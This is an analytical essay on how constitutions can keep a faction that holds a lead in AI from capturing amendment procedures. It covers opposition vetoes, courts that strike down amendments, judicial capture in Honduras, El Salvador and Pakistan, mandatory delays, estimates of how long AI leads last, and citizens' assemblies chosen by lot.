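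Bosnians have long argued about who may choose a group's representatives. In the half of the country where most Bosniaks and Croats live, each voter may vote for either the Bosniak or the Croat member of the three-person presidency. Željko Komšić won the Croat seat in 2018 and 2022, and the main Croat party complained that Bosniaks had elected him. Calling him a sham would be unfair, since he is a Croat and his supporters want politics to depend less on ethnicity. Still, a faction that controlled the larger group's votes could use the same rule to choose the smaller group's leaders. Preventing that would probably require an official list of who is a Croat.

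Politicians can also switch groups. In November 2001 David Trimble failed to become Northern Ireland's First Minister because only 29 of 59 unionists supported him. Three members of the Alliance Party, which is neither unionist nor nationalist, then registered as unionists, and four days after the first vote he won with 31 of 60. They did it to save the power-sharing government, but a faction could do the same for worse purposes. The law has since stopped members from changing their designation between elections unless they also change party.

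### Giving the veto to the opposition

Many countries have no permanent groups of this kind. The nearest equivalent there is the parliamentary opposition, and some constitutional designers want amendments to require the support of some of its members. Rogers and Bisarya, in *Constitutional Design After Backsliding*, cite the scholar Adem Abebe's "inclusive majoritarianism", which requires a majority that includes a set share of members from outside the government. Under Thailand's constitution, an amendment needs the agreement of 20 per cent of opposition members.

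Under Thailand's rule, Tisza would have had more trouble amending Hungary's constitution in 2026. It held 141 of the 199 seats and would have needed votes from 12 of the 58 opposition members. The small nationalist party Mi Hazánk had six seats, so at least six votes would have had to come from Fidesz and its ally.

However, a party with Tisza's seats could get round the rule without persuading anyone. If 15 of its members left and called themselves an opposition party, they would make up just over 20 per cent of the 73 opposition members and could still vote for the amendment. If the rule required half the opposition, 58 members would have to pretend to leave, which would be much harder to pass off as a real split.

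The constitution could prevent this by counting members according to the party they stood for at the last election. A faction would then have to create its sham opposition before the election and get people to vote for it. Russia shows that a government can do this. A Just Russia, founded in 2006 with the Kremlin's encouragement, sat in parliament as an opposition party. In March 2020 the lower house voted by 383 to nil, with 43 abstentions, for constitutional amendments that let Vladimir Putin run for president again. About 40 of the votes in favour came from parties other than Putin's, so the amendments would have passed under Thailand's rule too.

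Requiring consent from the largest opposition party would make the fraud harder, because the sham party would have to win more votes than any genuine opposition party. A faction with far better AI might still attempt this by running one campaign that praises the government and another that attacks it. The second campaign would have to seem sincere enough to win millions of votes, and the legislators it elected would still have to obey the faction.

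Rogers and Bisarya don't want the opposition to have an outright veto, because they think a small minority could then paralyse a government with lasting support. They suggest that if the opposition refused its consent, an amendment could still pass by winning a majority in one parliament and then a majority or supermajority in the next, after an election. That would stop a few bought legislators from blocking a reform forever, but it would also help a faction whose advantage lasted through the election.

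### Do vetoes make divisions worse?

Critics think group vetoes encourage the hostility they are supposed to contain. McCulloch describes the argument that parties compete to be their group's toughest defender, then use the threat of deadlock to extract concessions. Vetoes for named groups also leave out everyone else, which in Bosnia includes Jews, Roma and anyone who rejects an ethnic label.

One remedy is to avoid naming the groups that can start the procedure. In Northern Ireland, any 30 Assembly members can start it by petition, and nationalists and unionists have occasionally signed the same petition. The remedy is only partial, because unionists and nationalists are still the only groups counted separately in the vote that follows.

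There is also evidence that groups mostly use their vetoes for the intended purpose. McCulloch classified the subjects of petitions in Northern Ireland from 2011 to 2016, the busiest period, and judged that about 70 per cent involved a vital interest such as language, education or national symbols. Another 12 per cent were equality issues not specific to either community, and 18 per cent were questionable. The Assembly also kept passing laws. The Detail cites research by the law lecturer Alex Schwartz, who found that it had passed 86 since 2007, only 15 fewer than Scotland's parliament, which has no such veto.

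Both findings are about ordinary laws, which legislators can try to pass again next year. A group that can block a constitutional amendment has more bargaining power, and its leaders could demand major concessions for agreeing to something the country badly needs, such as a limit on how much of its police force the government may automate. A constitution could reduce this problem by listing the subjects on which the group has a veto, but any list will miss some sensitive subjects. In Northern Ireland, for example, a planned road became a sensitive issue because it would improve the link between Derry and Dublin.

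Another way to discourage hold-outs is to make them give reasons. The Committee on the Administration of Justice, a Belfast human rights group, argues in *Implementing the ‘Petition of Concern’* (2018) that the 1998 peace agreement required a committee to check each disputed proposal against equality and human rights standards, and that the Assembly never set this up properly. In November 2026 the Assembly's procedures committee proposed new rules, including one that would have an ad hoc committee examine a petition during the 14-day wait (Northern Ireland Assembly, *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern*).

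Tightening one veto may only push politicians towards another. Northern Ireland's ministers have a separate power to demand a cross-community vote within the government. They used it six times between 2011 and 2016, and another six times near the start of the term that began in 2020, when the DUP could no longer petition alone. CAJ's *Written evidence NI Ministers Elections and PoC Bill* (2021) suggests that this veto may have been replacing the petition.

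## Can courts strike down an amendment that has the votes?

A minority without a veto can still ask a court to stop an amendment. Judges usually compare a law with the constitution and strike it down if the two conflict. But an amendment is part of the constitution, so judges need a reason to rank some parts of the text above others.

A court with such a reason could help people resist an amendment that passed through bribery. By declaring the amendment void, it would give them the clear signal they no longer get from the vote count. But if the faction controls the court, the court will tell the same people that resistance is unlawful.

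### Amendments that no majority may pass

In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94, well over two-thirds, to let Hitler's government make laws without it, even laws that departed from the constitution. Storm troopers were in the building during the vote, and the 81 Communist members were in custody or in hiding. Garlicki and Roznai (2019), in *Introduction*, link Article 79(3) of Germany's present constitution to the experience of that period. The article forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy.

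Germany's Constitutional Court has never declared a constitutional provision void, according to *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution* (Landau, Dixon and Roznai, 2019). Article 79(3) may have deterred politicians from passing the amendments it forbids, or they may not have wanted to pass them.

Unamendable provisions have become common. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, finds them in 17 per cent of the constitutions written between 1789 and 1944 and 53 per cent of those written between 1989 and 2013. Most protect other provisions but not themselves, so a faction could first repeal the ban on amending term limits and then repeal the term limits. Portugal did something similar in 1989, when it removed collective ownership of the means of production from its list of unamendable principles. Roznai thinks courts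 should treat this manoeuvre as a fraud on the constitution, but nobody asked Portugal's court to rule on it.

India's constitution has no list of unamendable principles. In 1971 Indira Gandhi's Congress party won 44 per cent of the vote and 352 of the 518 seats in the lower house, just over two-thirds. It then passed amendments that weakened property rights and widened parliament's power to amend the constitution. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged them in a dispute over the monastery's land. In April 1973 the Supreme Court ruled by seven judges to six that parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its basic structure. The majority judges listed different features of that structure, including democracy, federalism and the separation of powers.

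Within two days the government made one of the six dissenters, Ajit Nath Ray, chief justice. It passed over three judges who were senior to him and had been in the majority, and all three resigned. Yet in 1975 Ray's court used the doctrine against an amendment that shielded Gandhi's election from legal challenge. Ray then assembled 13 judges to reconsider the doctrine, but dissolved the bench after two days. Parliament later barred courts from reviewing amendments at all, and in 1980 the court struck down that ban too.

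### Can parliament amend away its own limits?

Roznai argues that the people make a constitution and through it give some body, such as parliament, the power to amend it. Roznai compares that body to a trustee, who can manage a property but can't destroy it. An amendment that removes the principles on which the whole constitution rests replaces the constitution, which nobody authorised parliament to do. Under this theory, even a unanimous parliament could not abolish elections.

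The theory also limits what a faction can make permanent. In 2011 Bangladesh's parliament passed an amendment declaring parts of the constitution unamendable. Roznai argues that an amendment can't do this, because later legislators have the same power as those who passed it. If a faction used a brief AI lead to write its privileges into the constitution and declared them unamendable, a later two-thirds majority could still repeal them.

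Roznai says the people remain free to replace the constitution, though not through the amendment procedure. A faction can therefore hold a referendum or call a convention and claim to speak for the people, and one with very persuasive AI would have good reason to do so. Hugo Chávez took this route in Venezuela in 1999. *La limitación al poder presidencial en Colombia* (Benítez-R., 2022) recounts that the Supreme Court tried to impose limits from the old constitution on the process, and the new order abolished the court.

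The democratic objection to letting courts strike down amendments is that a handful of unelected judges can override a supermajority of elected legislators. Parliament can respond to a ruling against an ordinary law by amending the constitution, but if judges strike down the amendment, it has no lawful response unless the judges change their minds or the country adopts a new constitution.

Colombia shows that judges can overuse this power. *A Response to Luis Guillermo Guerrero* (Benítez R., 2026) criticises the country's Constitutional Court for twice striking down amendments that would have given temporary civil servants permanent jobs without the usual competitive examination. The court treated its own view of merit as an essential part of the constitution. In 2016 it struck down a plan for a special committee to investigate senior judges, and critics saw the ruling as self-protection.

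The objection is persuasive for an amendment on how to recruit civil servants, because voters who dislike the result can change it later, but it is much weaker for an amendment that stops voters from changing anything later. A court could meet most of the objection by intervening only to protect elections, basic political rights, and the independence of courts, although its own judges would have to decide what belongs on that list.

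### Why Colombia's president obeyed

President Álvaro Uribe was extremely popular, and both chambers of Colombia's Congress had backed a referendum on letting him run for a third term. On 26 February 2010 the Constitutional Court blocked the referendum by seven votes to two. Uribe said he would respect the ruling.

In 2005, the court had allowed Uribe to run for a second term but stressed that re-election was constitutional only once. Benítez-R. thinks the judges knew they could not win a confrontation with him then, since some of his allies had talked of civil disobedience if they lost. By stating a limit without yet enforcing it, the court avoided the confrontation and gave itself a precedent.

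By 2010 Uribe's coalition had split. The Conservative party, the Catholic Church and some members of his own government opposed a third term, and nobody proposed defying the court. The judges were also hard for him to control. The president, the Supreme Court and the Council of State each nominate some of them, and the Senate chooses among the nominees. Judges serve a single eight-year term, twice as long as a president's, and removing one takes a two-thirds vote of the Senate.

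Losing in court also hurt Uribe's side less than it might have. Colombia Reports' *Court votes against referendum* says his coalition already planned to register his former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, as its candidate. Santos won the election. The limit condition for a self-enforcing constitution requires low stakes like these.

The court considered how Uribe's supporters had won backing for the referendum as well as what the referendum would do. JURIST's *Colombia constitutional court strikes down Uribe third term referendum law* (2010) reports that one ground for the ruling was that the campaign had flagrantly exceeded donation limits. A vote count can't detect such violations. Judges who suspected that a chatbot had quietly steered voters would need similar evidence, but it would be in the records of a company that might belong to the faction.

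Courts rarely succeed as Colombia's did. Niger's Constitutional Court ruled in May 2009 against a referendum that would have kept President Mamadou Tandja in office. Tandja dissolved the court and held the referendum anyway. Soldiers overthrew him eight days before the Colombian ruling.

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2019) studied 234 incumbents in 106 countries in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*. They found that about a third of presidents who tried to overstay their term limits failed, mostly because of popular resistance. Courts mostly approved the attempts. The University of Virginia School of Law quotes Versteeg as saying that none of the attempts involved ignoring the constitution outright. About 40 per cent of attempts to amend the constitution failed, while attempts to get round the limit through a court failed only once, so a friendly court seems to be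 a safer route than an amendment.

### Judges first, then the constitution

Honduras's constitution limited presidents to one term and barred anyone from amending that limit. In late 2012 Congress removed four of the five judges on the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber after they struck down a law on purging the police. Landau (2015) notes in *Honduras* that Congress had no power to remove them and gave itself that power afterwards. On 22 April 2015 the new chamber declared the term limit inapplicable, saying it violated rights such as voters' free choice. Juan Orlando Hernández, who had led Congress when it removed the judges, was president by then and won a second term in 2017.

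The Honduran judges drew on a doctrine meant to protect constitutions. They hinted that the term limit conflicted with more basic principles, even though it was part of the original 1982 text. Landau and colleagues call the result an "unconstitutional constitution". Judges can declare that a provision doesn't apply even when the legislature has no power to amend it.

El Salvador's legislature moved faster, removing all five judges of the constitutional chamber on 1 May 2021, the first day of its new term. President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies had 64 of the 84 votes and needed 56. The judges declared their removal unconstitutional that night, but police escorted the replacements into the court. In September the new judges ruled that Bukele could seek a second consecutive term, despite a constitutional ban, and he won it in 2024. The legislature had meanwhile made the constitution easier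 to amend, and in 2025 it abolished the term limit.

El Salvador's Supreme Court judges serve nine-year terms, and a third of the seats come up every three years. These staggered terms did not protect the court, because two-thirds of the legislature could remove the judges as well as choose them. If a faction needs the same majority to remove judges as to amend the constitution, the court adds very little protection.

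Pakistan's government changed the Supreme Court's role and leadership by amendment. The 26th Amendment, in October 2024, let politicians choose the chief justice from the three most senior judges. Previously, the most senior judge got the post automatically. The 27th, in November 2025, created a Federal Constitutional Court and gave it many of the Supreme Court's powers. It got 64 of the 96 votes in the Senate, exactly two-thirds, including those of two opposition senators, and passed the lower house by 234 to 4. The president appointed the new court's first chief justice on the prime minister's advice.

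Anyone who wants to challenge the 27th Amendment must now do so in the court that the amendment created. In August 2026 the Supreme Court's registrar refused a former judge's petition against the amendment and directed him to the new court, according to APP's *SC Registrar’s Office returns petition challenging 27th Constitutional Amendment*. A month earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that appeals in cases brought under the national anti-corruption law also belonged to the new court (Ijaz, 2026, *Supreme Court rules it no longer has jurisdiction to hear NAB appeals*).

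A government can also sideline judges without dismissing them. Mohsin Akhtar Kayani was one of the most senior judges of the Islamabad High Court and a possible chief justice. Daily Pakistan's *Justice Mohsin Akhtar Kayani resigns in Protest over 'Judicial Interference'* says the transfer of three judges from other courts upset the order of seniority, and one of the three then became chief justice. In April 2026 Kayani was moved to Lahore, where he ranked 12th. Arab News' *Pakistan high court judge resigns citing executive’s ‘growing control’ over judicial institutions* reports that he resigned on 28 October, blaming the executive's "growing control" over the courts. Two Supreme Court judges had resigned over the 27th Amendment the year before. These protest resignations, like those in India in 1973, left vacancies that others could fill.

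### Six judges or 133 legislators

A faction needs far fewer people to control a court than to control a legislature. The number depends on how many judges must agree to strike down an amendment.

| Court | Votes needed to strike down an amendment or remove a term limit | Votes that can save an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 11 judges, simple majority | 6 | 6 |
| 11 judges, eight must agree | 8 | 4 |
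| 15 judges, simple majority | 8 | 8 |
| 15 judges, two-thirds must agree | 10 | 6 |

The rule in the second row saved Mexico's judicial reform in 2024. Requiring eight votes makes it harder for a captured court to delete a term limit, as Honduras's court did, but easier for a faction to protect an amendment it has already passed. A constitution could require a simple majority to strike down a new amendment and a larger one to set aside part of the original text.

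The faction may need even fewer judges if only part of the court hears each case. Suppose a court has 15 judges and its chief justice picks five for an important case. With the chief justice and two others on its side, the faction has a majority of the five. In October 2026 Pakistan's new court adopted rules that let its chief justice form the benches and decide how many judges sit on the larger ones (Malik 2026, *FCC puts CJ in charge of bench formation*). India's 13 judges all sat together in 1973, so nobody could choose a friendlier panel.

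Judges are harder to influence than legislators in some ways. They don't need campaign money, and they have to publish reasons that other lawyers can attack. A judge may also be more likely to report a bribe. But if each legislator has a 1 per cent chance of reporting an offer and each judge a 5 per cent chance, the risk of exposure is 74 per cent for approaching 133 legislators but only 26 per cent for approaching six judges.

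If the faction can appoint judges, it may not have to bribe any. In many countries, appointing them takes only a simple majority of one chamber.

### What better AI would add

Governments captured these courts without advanced AI, but a faction with a large AI lead could choose its judges more accurately. In 2017 Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a model that correctly predicted about 70 per cent of the US Supreme Court's decisions over two centuries. A much better system could study everything a judicial candidate had written and predict how they would vote on a particular amendment.

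Suppose a faction has appointed six of 11 judges, the other five oppose it, and it needs all six votes. If each appointee is 80 per cent likely to be loyal, the chance that all six are loyal is only 26 per cent. If better predictions raise each appointee's likelihood to 97 per cent, the chance rises to 83 per cent. Without those predictions, the faction would need about two more appointees to do as well. It could also look for loyal candidates with moderate reputations, whom the opposition would have little reason to resist.

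A faction could also use AI to search every clause and past judgment for legal weaknesses. While preparing for his American citizenship examination, the logician Kurt Gödel told a friend he had found a lawful way to turn the United States into a dictatorship. He never wrote it down, but Roznai mentions a common guess, that the amendment power could be used against democratic institutions and even against the amendment clause. The constitution's defenders could also use AI to find such gaps, but closing one might require an amendment, and so two-thirds of the votes, while the faction would only have to exploit the gap.

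A cruder tactic would be to flood the courts with cases. Suppose a court can decide 20,000 cases a year, and AI-written petitions raise the number it receives from 20,000 to 30,000. After three years it is 30,000 cases behind, or a year and a half's work. By then, an amendment under challenge may have taken effect. The faction's allies could also file deliberately weak challenges, hoping for an early judgment upholding the amendment.

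A backlog can also give a government a reason to reorganise the courts. Pakistan's government said its new court would clear cases faster, but nearly 56,000 were still pending in the two top courts in September 2026 (Malik, 2026, *FCC fails to reduce top courts' combined pendency*). Colombia's constitution offers some protection, because the Constitutional Court must review a constitutional referendum before the vote, even if nobody files a case. A rule like that would keep a flood of petitions from delaying the review, provided the judges put it ahead of their other cases.

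### Making a court harder to capture

Staggered terms work best against a short AI lead. If 11 judges serve 11-year terms and one leaves each year, a faction with no allies on the court needs six years to appoint a majority. A two-year lead would let it appoint only two judges, though that is enough if four others already favour it. The constitution also has to fix the number of judges and their retirement age, or the faction can create vacancies whenever it likes, as both of Hungary's recent governments did by changing judges' retirement ages. Until Germany wrote its court's size and the judges' 12-year terms into the constitution in December 2024, a simple majority could have changed them.

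Spreading nominations among several bodies helps if the faction doesn't control them all. In Colombia the president nominates candidates for three of the nine seats, too few for a majority. This protection weakens the longer a president stays in office, because the whole court changes over eight years. Benítez R. points out that the court's 2010 ruling relied partly on how Uribe's second term had already upset the timing of appointments and the independence of oversight bodies.

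Many countries require a supermajority to appoint judges, so that the opposition has a say. The rule doesn't protect that say when a faction already has two-thirds of the chamber, and the opposition can abuse it by blocking appointments when the faction has fewer seats. Spain requires a three-fifths vote in parliament to renew the council that appoints senior judges. The council's term ran out in December 2018, and the main parties didn't agree on new members until June 2024.

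A rule for deadlock therefore matters as much as the threshold. If a simple majority can choose the judge after three months of disagreement, the faction only has to wait three months. If the old judge stays until the parties agree, whichever side likes that judge will refuse to agree. Germany's two chambers each elect half the judges. Under a 2024 reform, if one chamber fails to fill a seat in time, the other may fill it, also by two-thirds. A deadlock then moves the choice to different politicians without lowering the threshold, although a party with a third of the votes in both chambers could still block every candidate. However, the two-thirds rule itself is in an ordinary law, which a simple majority could repeal. In 2017, a simple majority of the US Senate similarly abolished the 60-vote requirement for ending debate on Supreme Court nominees.

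Even if all these rules are in the constitution, a faction with enough votes can amend them unless the court can strike down amendments to its own appointment rules. India's Supreme Court did so in 2015. Parliament had voted without opposition to give the law minister and two outside members seats on a six-person commission to appoint judges. The court rejected the change by four to one, which left senior judges choosing their own colleagues. That result is hard to like, since few other democracies let judges do this. But if a court has to accept any change to how its members are chosen, a faction with two-thirds of parliament can replace the judges before they rule on its other amendments.

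## How much protection does a delay give?

Staggered terms slow a faction's capture of a court, but a constitution can delay the faction more directly by making every amendment wait. The public had five days to comment on Hungary's large amendment of July 2026. Under Sweden's rules, that amendment would have had to wait for an election.

### Ways to make an amendment wait

Sweden's parliament has to pass an amendment twice, with an election in between. The Netherlands does the same but sets a higher threshold for the second vote. Rogers and Bisarya favour such rules because voters can remove a government before it changes the constitution. If voters re-elect the government, its majority has proved more than temporary.

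Some American states require their legislatures to pass an amendment in two successive sessions. *Strengthening State Constitutions* (Huber 2024) cites a count by the political scientist John Dinan of 15 such states, 11 of which require a simple majority each time and four a supermajority. It also cites a table that lists only 12. Every state except Delaware also requires voters to approve amendments.

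A faction can choose when to start, so the shortest possible wait matters more than the average one.

| Place | Vote before the election | Vote after the election | Shortest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Simple majority | Simple majority | Nine months from the proposal reaching parliament to the election |
| Netherlands | Simple majority in both chambers | Two-thirds in both chambers | Until the next lower-house election, however soon |
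| Pennsylvania | Simple majority in both chambers | Simple majority in both chambers, then a referendum | Three months from publication to the election |

With elections every four years, a proposal passed at a random moment waits an average of two years for the next one, but a proposal passed a month before an election waits only a month. Sweden's nine-month rule prevents such a short wait, unless five-sixths of parliament's constitution committee agree to an exception.

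A constitution can also let an amendment pass at once but postpone its effect. The American constitution does this for ordinary laws that change the pay of members of Congress, which take effect only after the next House election. Haiti's constitution bars a president from benefiting from an amendment approved under their own government. These rules remove the immediate reward, but a waiting period gives less protection than a second vote. Suppose 133 of Hungary's 199 members passed an amendment that would take effect after the next election. Their opponents would need to win 133 seats to repeal it in time. If the amendment instead needed a second two-thirds vote after the election, 67 seats would be enough to defeat it.

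### Does the delay outlast the lead?

Suppose a faction's AI is four months ahead of its rivals', and its amendment has to wait four years for a second vote. After four months, the rivals will have AI as good as the faction's original system. They can then spend the remaining three years and eight months using it to check the faction's claims and run their own campaign.

Public support may also fall during a delay, as the effects of AI persuasion faded in experiments. Rogers and Bisarya describe how President Uribe's opponents in Colombia used parliamentary procedure to slow his plans. Support for one referendum fell from 81 per cent to 46 per cent in six months.

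But the faction will keep improving its AI too. If both sides progress at the same speed, the rivals will still be four months behind at the second vote. Whether that matters depends on the task. The opposition can find a hidden clause in an amendment with AI that is good enough, even if it isn't the best in the world. But it may need AI as good as the faction's to protect its computers from the faction's attacks.

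### How long do AI leads last?

The best public evidence compares closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it measured the time back to the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The average rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with.

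A newer estimate is similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap looks larger on tests that developers can't see in advance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, partly on private tests, and found it about eight months behind, while the developer's own figures implied about two. *How far behind are open models* also finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months as of October.

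A faction's real lead could be longer than any of these figures, because a rival that downloads an equally good model still needs data centres to run it. If the faction can hold a million conversations at once and the opposition only ten thousand, the faction has a large advantage even with identical models. It may also have years of records showing which arguments work on which people.

Companies may also have better models than those they have released, as both Epoch AI and Raschka point out. If a company uses a model privately for six months before releasing it, and open models take another four months to match it, the company has had a ten-month lead, which is longer than Sweden's minimum wait.

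A faction in government could extend its lead by cutting off its rivals' supplies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind because of American limits on renting computing power and tighter security against distillation (training a model on another model's output).

A faction's lead can be smaller than the gap between open and closed models. Its opponents could use closed models too, unless every leading company sided with the faction or refused to serve them.

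### When waiting helps the leader

If AI speeds up AI research, the leader may pull further ahead during the delay. Suppose the faction starts four months ahead and its rivals keep progressing at a steady pace. The table shows how long the rivals would need to reach the faction's current level.

| Faction's speed compared with rivals' | Lead after one year | Lead after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters as fast | 1 month | None |
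| The same | 4 months | 4 months |
| One and a half times as fast | 10 months | 28 months |
| Twice as fast | 16 months | 52 months |

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. Their condition is that the product of three quantities is above 1: how much progress extra research effort brings, how much better AI becomes as its algorithms improve, and how much better AI adds to research effort. They put the first at about 1 and the second at about 6.5, so the third has to be above about 0.15. Each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would therefore have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

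Their rough estimate is 9 per cent, which gives a product of about 0.6. By this calculation the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be strengthening. Shortages of computing power, data or human researchers could also limit it. The figures are very uncertain. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses AI risks, two of the paper's authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

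A lead can grow even if the feedback stays below that threshold, because the faction only has to improve faster than its rivals. Epoch AI found that the best closed models were 8 points ahead of the best open ones. If each point makes researchers 9 per cent more productive, those using the closed models would be about twice as productive as those using the open ones (1.09⁸ ≈ 2). Their AI wouldn't necessarily improve twice as fast, since experiments still take time and computing power.

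The measured gaps have not grown dramatically so far. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Cunningham and colleagues also consider that AI might get much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work. A faction could then pull far ahead in AI research but gain little in persuasion or bargaining.

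A growing AI lead is most dangerous when the constitution accepts a delay in place of a high threshold. A Dutch government with 80 of the 150 lower-house seats can pass an amendment's first vote there, then use its AI to win the other 20 seats it needs for the second. A rule that required two-thirds both times would stop it at the first vote.

### How El Salvador removed its delay

Until 2025, amending El Salvador's constitution required the approval of two successive legislatures, the first by a simple majority and the second by two-thirds. In February 2024, President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies won 57 of the 60 seats in the new legislature. On 29 April, two days before the new members took office, the outgoing legislature voted to let a single legislature amend the constitution by a three-quarters vote. The new legislature ratified this change in January 2025.

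On 31 July 2025 El Salvador's legislature both approved and ratified indefinite presidential re-election, by 57 votes to 3. It also lengthened the presidential term from five years to six. Under the old rule, these amendments would have had to wait for the legislature elected in 2027.

El Salvador's old rule applied to its own removal but gave little protection. It required a new legislature to ratify an amendment, but it did not require the election to come after the first vote. The outgoing legislature therefore approved the change after Salvadorans had already elected the members who would ratify it. Abolishing the delay was also no harder than making any other amendment. A delay of several years protects little if a faction can abolish it in nine months and then amend the constitution in a day.

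A stronger rule would count only elections held after the first vote, and would make any change to the delay wait at least as long as the longest delay it removes. Otherwise a faction can start by changing the least protected rule, as Fidesz did in 2010 when it used a two-thirds vote to repeal a four-fifths requirement. Exceptions to the delay need the same protection. In Finland, a faction with 167 of the 200 seats can declare an amendment urgent and skip the wait for an election.

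Bukele was popular enough that he might have won re-election rights in 2027 anyway. But voters would at least have known about the proposal when they chose the legislature that would decide it.

A delay for amendments also doesn't cover changes made by ordinary law. Rogers and Bisarya describe how Poland's Law and Justice party gained control over the courts, prosecutors and much of the media between 2015 and 2019 with a simple majority and no amendments. Sweden partly addresses this by letting as few as ten members of parliament hold up a law affecting certain fundamental rights for 12 months. Even a short pause can help. After Poland's opposition won the Senate in 2019, it used the 30 days allowed for debating each bill to get outside legal opinions and organise public resistance.

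### The cost of being slow

Delays also hold up amendments that a country needs. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to train AI to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, reaching the same level after four years would take about one-eightieth as much computing power. An amendment that restricted only AI trained with more than a set amount could be out of date before it took effect.

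The delay may even protect the faction. Suppose its opponents propose an amendment to limit how much of the police force the government can automate. If the amendment has to wait four years, the government may have replaced most of the officers by then.

Rogers and Bisarya warn that slow government can frustrate voters and make them more willing to support a leader who promises to push past the rules. If the constitution is too hard to change, such a leader may replace it entirely or break the law. They cite the Central African Republic, whose constitution barred any amendment of presidential term limits. The ban caused a crisis when the end of a presidential term coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic.

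Some constitutions allow faster amendments in emergencies. In Pennsylvania, two-thirds of each chamber can send an urgent amendment to the voters without waiting for a second session. But a faction with two-thirds can claim that its amendment is urgent, and if it also has much better AI, it may be able to persuade the public that this is true.

It would be safer to let urgent amendments take effect immediately but expire soon after the next election unless the new parliament confirmed them. The faction could still do lasting damage in the meantime by dismissing judges or postponing the election. The fast route would therefore have to exclude changes to the courts, elections or the amendment rule.

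## Are randomly selected citizens harder to capture?

A delay gives people time to examine an amendment, but it doesn't make that anyone's job. A constitution could give the job to a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot (sortition) who hear evidence on a question, discuss it and vote.

The assembly could hold a veto over constitutional amendments. After parliament passed an amendment, officials would draw 100 citizens, and the amendment would take effect only if at least 67 of them approved. Equality by Lot's *Sortition & Referenda* (2011) describes a similar idea for ordinary laws, in which a vote by a random sample of the public replaces a referendum. newDemocracy's *Research and Development Note* (2018) would also have one group propose constitutional changes and another evaluate them, because people find it hard to judge their own work impartially. The note says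 nobody has tested its full model.

### Advice in British Columbia and Ireland

The best-known assemblies could only give advice. The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform had 160 members. In October 2004 they voted 146 to 7 for a proportional system in which voters rank the candidates, and they disbanded after reporting that December. The provincial government put the plan to a referendum in 2005. Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005) gives the two thresholds as 60 per cent of the vote and a majority in at least 48 of 79 districts. The plan won a majority in 77 districts but fell just short of 60 per cent overall. In a second referendum in 2009, it got only 39.1 per cent, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia.

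In Ireland, an amendment must pass both houses of parliament and then win a simple majority in a referendum. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians, with an independent chair, recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62 per cent of voters approved it two years later. An assembly of 99 citizens spent five months on abortion, and in 2018 about 66 per cent of voters repealed the country's near-total ban. Democracy Technologies counted four recommendations since 2012 that had reached a referendum, three of which had passed. After that count, in March 2024, voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that followed another assembly's work. The government had changed the assembly's proposal on care, so the result doesn't clearly show what voters thought of the citizens' recommendations.

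In both places, elected politicians decided whether to hold an assembly and what to do with its advice. They can also cancel one, as Geneva's government did in February 2026. It called off an assembly on democracy weeks before the start date, after a majority in the cantonal parliament opposed it. Swissinfo's *Are citizens’ assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?* reports that a thousand people had already registered. An assembly would be useless as a gatekeeper if a faction could cancel it, so the constitution would have to require the assembly and guarantee its funding.

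### Nobody can run for the seats

A faction can't win seats in a randomly selected assembly by funding candidates, redrawing districts or dividing the opposition. In Hungary, 6,000 well-placed voters could give it ten more seats in parliament. Winning over as many people would add only a tenth of a member on average to a randomly selected assembly of 100. Members have no party leader who can end their careers, and they go home soon after the vote, so the faction can't keep a blocking minority in place from one assembly to the next.

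A lottery also protects against organised groups that flood an open consultation. DemocracySpot's *New publication* describes an online forum where Americans cast about 3.6 million votes on questions for President Obama. Seven of the ten most popular questions on the budget were about legalising marijuana because of a campaign by a pressure group. A faction with thousands of AI-run accounts could do this much more easily, but fake accounts can't sit in an assembly if organisers check who the members are.

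### What 100 people would approve

Suppose officials draw members at random from the whole population, everyone drawn serves, and each member votes as they would have before the assembly began. The number of yes votes then follows the same formula as the number of American states that ratify an amendment. The table also shows an assembly of 1,000, the size the political scientist Robert Dahl suggested.

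| Public support for the amendment | Chance that 67 of 100 approve | Chance that 667 of 1,000 approve |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1% | Less than 0.01% |
| 60% | 9% | Less than 0.01% |
| 65% | 38% | 14% |
| 70% | 78% | 99% |

An assembly of 100 would therefore stop most amendments that had only narrow public support, even if the electoral system had turned that support into two-thirds of the seats in parliament. It would give little protection if the faction had already changed public opinion. If AI persuasion raised support from 55 to 70 per cent before the draw, the amendment's chance of approval would rise from 1 to 78 per cent. A larger assembly would reflect the new opinion more reliably.

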